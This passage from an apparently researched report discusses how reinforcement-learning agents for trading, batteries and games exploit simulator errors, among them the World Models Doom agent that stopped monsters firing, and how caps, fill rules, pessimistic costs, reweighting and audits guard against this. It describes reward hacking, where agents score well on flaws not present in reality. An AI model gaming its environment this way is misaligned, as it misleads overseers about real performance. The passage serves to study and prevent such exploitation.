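|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the large gap | 1 | 12 cents | 5 cents | 7 cents |
| Uses all three gaps | 3 | 18 cents | 15 cents | 3 cents |

The simulator prefers the second policy because it trades more, as it did with policies A and B.

Real wear also depends on temperature, charging speed and how long the battery stays nearly full. *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost* (2021) trained agents under two wear formulas, one based on the depth of each complete cycle and one a linear approximation. In an example run, the agent trained on the approximation made eight additional sizeable cycles, which the paper describes as unprofitable. Both formulas included a cost for wear, so the extra cycles resulted from how the approximation calculated that cost, not from leaving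 it out.

*Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025) measured the effect of leaving out wear for a system of building batteries and electric cars. Operating costs appeared 34.44% lower in summer and 31.58% lower in winter, savings that the paper calls unrealistic. Wear is itself an operating cost, so leaving it out would lower the total even if the charging schedule stayed the same. The percentages therefore show how much the simulator understates costs, but not how much money an owner would lose by following a schedule that ignores wear.

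Simplifying the rest of the battery model has a smaller measured effect. *A Review of Lithium-Ion Battery Models in Techno-economic Analyses of Power Systems* (2021) cites a study in which a simple model, based only on power and stored energy, overstated trading income by up to 10% compared with a more detailed model.

Some developers limit the number of battery cycles instead of subtracting the cost of wear from the reward. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning-based Energy Arbitrage Strategies in Imbalance Settlement Mechanism* (2024), a backup controller overrides the agent when it tries to discharge the battery after reaching a daily limit. This protects the battery from extreme use, but because the reward still leaves out wear, an agent with cycles to spare can gain reward from a trade that earns 3 cents and causes 5 cents of wear.

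### Agents that exploit learned models

A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict what will happen after each action. An agent can then practise inside the model instead of in the real environment. The generative market simulators described earlier use the same idea.

The best-known early case of exploitation comes from *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned copy of the video game Doom. The agent had to survive while monsters shot fireballs at it, but in early experiments it found a way of moving that stopped them from shooting. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, notes that the agent could also extinguish approaching fireballs, which is impossible in the real game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), explains that policies that exploit the model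 usually visit situations unlike those in its training data, where its predictions are wrong.

The temperature setting controls how random the model's predictions are. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Policies trained at this setting usually achieved the perfect score of 2,100 inside the model, but in the real game they did worse than random play, which scores about 210. As with domain randomisation, adding randomness made the model harder to exploit, but adding too much made the simulated game too difficult to learn.

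Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, try to repair a faulty model after training. The model generates pairs of short imagined sequences, and a judge picks the more physically realistic one. The judge has to ignore success at the task, since an agent that walks through a wall may well reach its goal sooner. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sequences, the method sets

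chance that the judge prefers the first = 1 / (1 + e^(*L*₂ − *L*₁))

and adjusts the model to make the judge's actual choices more likely. To save labels, RENEW trains several copies of the model and asks mostly about situations in which their predictions disagree. The table shows the percentage of maze moves that the model predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 labels, averaged over ten random seeds.

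| Maze size | Before | Labels spread evenly | Labels where models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In these tests, the judge was a program that knew the true outcomes, so human labels would probably contain more mistakes. The percentages measure the model's accuracy, not the real performance of an agent trained in it. In a maze with 200 possible moves, 97.2% accuracy leaves about six errors, and a single passable wall could create a false shortcut.

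The method would also be harder to apply to markets. Almost anyone can see that a robot should not pass through a wall, but few people could tell whether a simulated price recovers too quickly after a large order.

### A check that found little exploitation

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) checked whether a planning agent exploited its world model and found little sign of it. They tested the agent on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which it swings up a two-part pendulum by driving one joint. The returns that the model predicted differed only slightly from those the agent earned, over three random seeds with ten test episodes each.

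At each step, their agent starts from its latest observation and uses its model to simulate five action sequences, each 15 steps long. It adjusts each sequence once to raise the predicted return, takes only the first action of the best one, then observes the result and plans again. Fifteen steps are about 3% of an episode, so an error has little time to grow before the next observation corrects it. The Doom agent, by contrast, learned a complete policy inside its model, in games of up to 2,100 steps.

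Spieler and Behnke credit the short planning horizon and the repeated planning. Two other features may also have helped. The agent kept adding its own experience to the model's training data, so the model could learn about the situations the agent chose to visit. The search also used only 75 model evaluations per step, compared with 120,000 for two older planners, which made it less likely to find a rare error in the model.

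The check covers only one task, and Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that their models of other tasks may be less accurate. In separate tests with a version that normally plans three steps ahead, planning further ahead sometimes made performance worse, possibly because of model errors. This fits the earlier theoretical result that planning with even a slightly inaccurate model is safe only over a short horizon.

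With a short horizon, the agent can miss the later consequences of its actions. Frauenknecht and colleagues keep the horizon long and restrict where the agent may use the model. They train several networks on varied samples of the same data and end an imagined run when the networks disagree too much or when small uncertainties have added up. With this method, a small unicycle robot called the Mini Wheelbot used 11 minutes of real driving to learn to race, and it clearly outperformed a conventional planning controller. But that controller differs in many ways, so the result does not isolate the benefit of ending runs early.

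### How markets differ

In all of these cases, an optimiser found behaviour that depended on a simulator's error, so the problem is not specific to finance. Some of the remedies, however, depend on features that markets lack. A robot's motors and gears wear out, but they do not change because other people have learned its policy. A simulator that is accurate for one trading agent can become wrong when others copy that agent. In DX Research Group's token market, agents making the same purchase drove up the price for one another.

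Robots are also easier to test than trading agents, because a trader cannot repeat the same market day. Muratore and colleagues ran 40 four-second trials with the ball, starting from eight fixed positions.

Planning again after each observation also helps less in a market. The pendulum's next position shows directly whether the model was right, but a trading agent that buys sees a new price and cannot tell how much of the change its order caused. Checking whether several models agree may not help either, because if they all learned from recorded prices that the agent's orders never affected, they could all predict that those orders have no effect.

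Batteries share features of both settings. Their wear follows physical laws and doesn't depend on who else owns a battery. But if enough agents learn to charge in the same cheap hours, their demand will raise the price of electricity then.

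## Position limits, varied costs and other safeguards

Developers rarely know every error in a market simulator, so safeguards are most useful when they don't require that knowledge. The simplest safeguards restrict what the agent can do.

### Position and participation limits

A position limit caps how much the agent may hold, and a participation limit caps its orders at a share of market volume. Buehler and colleagues build limits into the cost formula by making the cost infinite outside the allowed range.

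A position limit caps how much the agent can hold, but it doesn't remove the false profit. In the bid-ask bounce example, the scalper earned $3.90 a day per share in the simulator but actually lost $3.90. With a limit of 1,000 shares, an agent that maximises expected reward will hold all 1,000, making $3,900 a day in the simulator while actually losing $3,900.

A cap on order size as a share of volume works the same way. Suppose the earlier forecast, worth 10 basis points, applies to a stock with a daily volume of $1 billion. The simulator charges a flat 5 basis points, but the real cost follows the square-root law and reaches 20 basis points for an order of 1% of daily volume. Simulated profit grows with order size, so the agent always trades up to the cap.

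| Cap, share of daily volume | Order | Simulated profit | Real profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028% | $0.28 million | $139 | $185 |
| 0.11% | $1.1 million | $556 | $370 |
| 0.44% | $4.4 million | $2,222 | −$1,481 |
| 5% | $50 million | $25,000 | −$174,000 |

The best cap here is 0.11%. A cap a quarter as large keeps half of the profit, while one four times as large produces a loss four times the size of the profit at the best cap. This favours a tight cap when the right one is uncertain. Caps help most when the developer has only a rough idea of impact, because a developer who could calculate the best cap would already know the impact formula and could charge the agent for impact directly.

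The cap also has to limit the agent's total trading over the day, because an agent that takes 5% of every minute's volume trades 5% of the day's volume. Chaouki and co-authors found that hard limits can disrupt training.

Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026) describes a restriction on direction as well as size. The firm let a reinforcement learning agent trade only towards a target position from a separate long-term forecast. On any one day, the agent could buy a given share or sell it, but not both. This rules out all same-day round trips in a share, including those that would exploit a faulty impact model.

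The agent could still exploit errors in the timing of prices. Agents trained with SAC learned erratic rules, in which a small change in inputs could greatly change the trade. According to the article, the most likely explanation is overfitting to noise. Starting episodes from random states did not solve the problem, but switching to PPO produced smoother rules and higher profits on simulated days. The article reports no trading costs or live fills, and it doesn't compare the agent with an unrestricted one, so it doesn't show how much the restriction helped.

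### Execution rules

A developer can also make the simulator fill orders at the next price instead of the one the agent has just seen. This removes the scalper's advantage, because the next price is equally likely to be the bid or the ask, whichever the last one was.

| Fill rule | Scalper's average result over 390 steps |
|---|---|
| Last traded price | +$3.90 |
| Next traded price | $0.00 |
| Next traded price, plus a half-spread charge | −$3.90 |
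| Real quotes | −$3.90 |

The delay removes the false profit and the half-spread charge adds the missing cost. Together they give the right answer if successive trades are independent. If a trade at the bid had a 60% chance of being followed by another, the scalper's purchases would still fill 0.2 cents below the mid-price on average. Using recorded quotes, where available, avoids this problem. With daily data, the usual equivalent of the delay is to fill at the next day's opening price instead of the close that produced the signal.

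The simulator needs a rule for the part of an order that exceeds the available volume. If it cancels the excess for free, an agent gains by always ordering far too much. Each order then fills up to the cap. Because the cap depends on the volume in the same step, the agent trades more whenever volume is high, though no real trader knows that volume in advance. Basing the cap on the previous step's volume removes this advantage.

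An agent can also raise its score by skipping the expensive part of an order, unless the simulator charges for the shortfall, for instance by completing the order at the day's last price. Hudson River Trading's PPO agent tended to trade less than its target.

Under a strict rule for limit orders, the simulator fills a purchase only after the recorded price has fallen below the limit. By then the exchange would normally have filled every buy order at the limit price, so the developer doesn't have to guess the agent's place in the queue. But the simulator includes every purchase where the price moved against the agent and leaves out those where the price touched the limit and then rose. As a result, a market maker that is profitable in reality could lose money in the simulation.

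There is better evidence that execution rules matter than that any particular rule is right. Xue's delayed fills and the queue assumptions of Danait and co-authors both changed the results, but neither experiment shows which rule matches real fills.

### Pessimistic costs

After repairing their generative simulator, Coletta and colleagues preferred one that was too hard to one that was too easy. Their preference is supported when costs are the only error. Doing nothing scores zero, so the winning policy scores at least zero in the simulator. If the simulator charges every trade at least its real cost, that policy earns at least as much in reality, apart from luck. A developer who overcharges can therefore lose at most the profit the best policy would have made. Undercharging has no such limit, because the loss grows with the amount traded.

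Suppose four signals each let an agent trade 100 shares a day, for gains of 1, 3, 6 and 12 cents a share before costs. The real cost is 2 cents a share.

| Cost charged in training | Signals the agent trades on | Simulated profit | Real profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 1, 3, 6 and 12 | $22 | $14 |
| 2 cents | 3, 6 and 12 | $15 | $15 |
| 5 cents | 6 and 12 | $8 | $14 |
| 10 cents | 12 | $2 | $10 |
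| 15 cents | None | $0 | $0 |

Charging nothing and charging 5 cents do equal damage here, but weak signals are usually more common than strong ones. If the agent could trade 3,000 shares a day on the weakest signal, the simulator without costs would show a profit of $51 a day while the agent actually lost $15. The results of charging 5 cents would not change.

At 15 cents the agent stops trading, and a good strategy looks worthless. A learning agent may stop sooner, as Karzanov and co-authors' agents often did until the researchers raised the fee gradually. Gradual increases might also help when the fee is deliberately high, though that experiment did not test such a fee.

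Exaggerating market impact can make it profitable for an agent to manipulate the price. In the earlier simulator, where a trade skips its own permanent impact, round trips just break even with γ = 1 and *a* = 0.5. If a cautious developer doubles the permanent impact γ to 2 but leaves the temporary cost *a* unchanged, the agent can make 16 cents by buying four shares and selling them again. Raising the temporary cost instead is safe in this model.

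### Varied costs

A developer who is unsure of the costs can draw the fee, the spread and the impact coefficient at random for each training episode, as robotics researchers do with friction and delay.

For simple costs, this changes less than one might expect. If the agent cannot tell which fee applies, its average reward is

average profit before fees − average fee × amount traded

This equals the reward from charging the average fee every time. The same holds for the coefficient *Y* in the square-root law, because the cost of an order is proportional to *Y*. In both cases, random draws add noise to training without changing the best policy. The robot example was different because a one-step delay could make a correction fail completely, so an average delay would not have had the same effect.

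Varied costs can help in three situations. The first is when the agent can observe the cost, such as the current spread, and adapt to it. In the example of the 10-basis-point forecast, suppose *Y* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. An agent that can't observe *Y* should trade $1.1 million and will earn $370 on average. An agent that can observe it should trade $4.4 million when *Y* is 0.5 and $0.5 million when *Y* is 1.5, earning about $820 on average.

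Varying the costs also matters if the objective penalises bad outcomes. An agent trained for the worst case behaves as if *Y* were always 1.5, which is another form of pessimism. Variation matters too for frictions that are not proportional, such as delays, volume caps and rejected orders, because these change what the agent holds afterwards.

The evidence from trading is indirect, because neither the rising fee used by Karzanov and co-authors nor the three cost levels in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* varied at random within training. The successes with real robots are encouraging, but those robots also failed when every version of the simulator lacked the same effect. Similarly, varying fees from 1 to 20 basis points doesn't prepare an agent for market impact if its orders never move the simulated price.

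### Removing false profit from simulated prices

An agent trained on recent history to hedge options may learn that the market usually rises, and mix a bet on that rise into its hedge. To prevent this, Buehler and colleagues, at JP Morgan and Imperial College London, change the probabilities of simulated price paths until no strategy has a positive expected gain after costs.

The method has three steps:

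1. Generate many price paths from the simulator.
2. Train an agent that starts with nothing to make as much money as it can after costs, allowing for risk.
3. Reduce the weight of the paths on which this agent gains, and raise the weight of those on which it loses.

For a trader with exponential utility, the new weight of a path is

weight = e^(−profit) / average of e^(−profit)

where profit is the agent's gain on that path, scaled by its risk aversion.

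Suppose a share rises by $1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise falls by $1, and a trade costs 10 cents. Buying gains 20 cents on average before the cost and 10 cents after it. The formula changes the probabilities to 55% and 45%, which reduces the average gain before the cost to 10 cents. This equals the cost, so buying no longer makes a profit on average. Without a trading cost, the new probabilities would be 50% each. The method therefore removes only the part of the expected gain that exceeds the trading cost.

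Buehler and colleagues first applied this reweighting to 100,000 simulated 30-day paths for the EURO STOXX 50 share index and options on it. They generated the paths with a statistical model fitted to past data and assumed a proportional trading cost of 0.001. On new paths, the reweighting brought the expected gains on the options within the trading cost. They then trained another agent to look for profit in the reweighted market, and its results clustered tightly around zero. This check was lenient because they doubled the trading cost to 0.002, which makes any remaining profit harder to find.

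In the hedging test, which used a neural-network simulator, one agent learned in the original market and another in the reweighted one. Each hedged the sale of a digital call option, which pays a fixed sum if the index ends above a set level. When both traded in the original market, the agent trained in the reweighted market had fewer extreme results. Subtracting the pure profit-seeking strategy from the other agent's trades made the two agents' results match, which suggests that the difference came from the bet on rising prices.

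Buehler and colleagues then shifted the path probabilities against the agent trained in the original market. Even a small shift made its results much worse but hardly changed the other agent's. The test shows that the first agent's hedge relied on the trend, but not how often real markets would expose this weakness, because the researchers chose the shifts to expose it.

Reweighting also removes real opportunities. In an earlier paper, Buehler and colleagues note that selling put options, which insure the buyer against a fall, earns a premium on average for good economic reasons. They call such effects "not statistically incorrect" but think their size and persistence are less certain than a model assumes. Removing them makes sense for an agent that should only reduce risk, but an agent meant to profit from forecasts would learn to do nothing in the reweighted market.

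The method cannot fix a simulator in which a strategy can profit without risk of loss, as the scalper does at a fixed mid-price, because no choice of weights on the paths can bring that strategy's average gain down to zero. It also takes prices as given, so it doesn't remove profits the agent makes by moving prices itself. Any profit that the agent in the second step fails to find may also remain.

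### Auditing the simulator

Some checks need only strategies that should lose money. A strategy that trades at random has no forecast, so it should lose its trading costs on average:

expected result = −cost per share × shares traded

Price moves make the result of a single run noisy. A developer can remove this noise by running the same orders twice, with purchases and sales swapped the second time. If prices don't respond to orders, the price moves cancel exactly, and the two results add up to minus the total cost. When the scalper's orders are filled at the last traded price, the two results add up to zero, which shows that the simulator charges no spread.

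Testing with random trades misses errors that depend on timing, such as a half-spread charge that is right for a random trader but too low for the scalper. An audit therefore also needs naive strategies that follow a simple rule, such as buying after every fall or quoting at a fixed distance from the best prices. The fixed-distance strategy exposed flaws in LOBGAN. If the simulator includes impact, the audit should also test round trips that buy slowly and sell fast, buy in many small orders and sell in one large one, or switch rapidly between buying and selling.

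A developer can train an agent to search for simulator errors that nobody thought of. The developer first makes prices unpredictable, for instance by reversing the sign of each mid-price change at random while keeping the recorded spreads. No forecast can then work, so if the agent earns money on average, it must be exploiting the simulator. The agent should have loose position limits, no risk penalty and a wide choice of orders, including one-sided quotes like those that Coletta and colleagues allowed.

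After each repair, the developer should train a new attacker, because the old one learned to exploit only the error that was fixed. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, since the agent trained by Tsaknaki and co-authors missed most of the available profit even in a market built to be exploitable. When the impact formula is known, a numerical optimiser or a proof gives a stronger check.

### Small live orders

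None of these audits shows whether simulated fills match real ones. The developer can test this by sending small real orders, having the simulator fill the same orders at the same moments, and comparing the price, the quantity filled and the delay. Checking the fill rate takes few orders. If the simulator predicts that 60% of limit orders will fill and only 50 of 100 real ones do, the gap is already about two standard errors. Paper trading can't replace this test, since it understated slippage in the tests by Yu, Zhou and co-authors.

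Measuring impact requires larger orders. If individual costs vary as much as in the Citigroup data, a developer would need about 3,000 orders the size of Claude's $67,000 bitcoin purchase for the estimated impact to reach two standard errors. At 100 times the size, roughly 30 orders would be enough, but they would total $200 million. The developer can raise the order size in stages and stop when costs exceed the simulator's forecast.

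The size of each test order should be random, which removes the bias that arises when traders save large orders for good moments. The results still apply only to the order sizes and market conditions tested.

### What regulators require

EU law makes limited deployment compulsory for investment firms that use trading algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), usually called RTS 6, covers both testing and trading limits:

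| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before deployment or a substantial update | Test, away from live systems, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and still works in stressed markets |
| At deployment | Set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the strategy's positions and the number of trading venues |
| On every order | Block orders with extreme prices, values or volumes, and limit the number of messages |
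| Every year | Check that systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |

The firm must also adjust its risk limits as the impact of its orders changes with prices and liquidity. But the testing articles set no standard for how a simulator should model spreads, fills or impact. They are meant to prevent disorderly markets, so an agent that loses a little on every small trade could pass every test. The annual volume test checks whether the software can handle the traffic, not whether orders would fill at the expected prices.

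In February 2026, the EU's securities regulator issued non-binding guidance on these rules (ESMA, 2026). ESMA counts retraining a machine-learning component as a change that may call for new tests, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It says firms should apply size limits to the whole order as well as to the child orders it is split into, because limits on the child orders alone would let an oversized order through. A simulator that calculates market impact separately for each child order makes a similar mistake. ESMA also considers it good practice for firms to measure the impact of their orders during trading and update their limits accordingly.

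The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. They must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders outside set price or size ranges, and apparent duplicates, as the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Title 17*.

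FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has found firms that ignored available liquidity and the time it takes to recover when they set these limits. Its *Market Access Rule* lists checks on market impact and average daily volume among effective practices. It also recommends comparing the price of each piece of a large order with the price when the first piece was sent, to catch a gradual rise. Like the EU limits, these controls stop dangerous orders but do not test whether a strategy's backtest was realistic.

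Other US rules cover how firms advertise backtests. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) sets conditions for "hypothetical performance", which includes backtested results, according to Dechert's *Take Two*. An adviser must have policies to ensure that the results are relevant to the intended audience, and must give that audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations. According to Troutman Pepper (2022), the SEC believes that advisers generally could not meet these conditions in advertisements to a mass audience. The rule does not prescribe a cost model, so an adviser could in principle show a backtest that omits market impact if the audience has enough information to understand how the omission affects the results.

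Brokers face separate restrictions. In 2026 FINRA proposed letting them show projected returns under certain conditions, but the proposal does not cover backtests, according to K&L Gates' *FINRA Meets the Marketing Rule* (2026).

Rule 4.41 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission requires a warning beside simulated results for futures and other commodity interests. One standard version, which LegalFix reproduces, states that the results may have compensated too little or too much for market factors "such as lack of liquidity". The wording is the same whether a backtest charges realistic costs or none, so an investor still has to ask how the simulator filled its orders.
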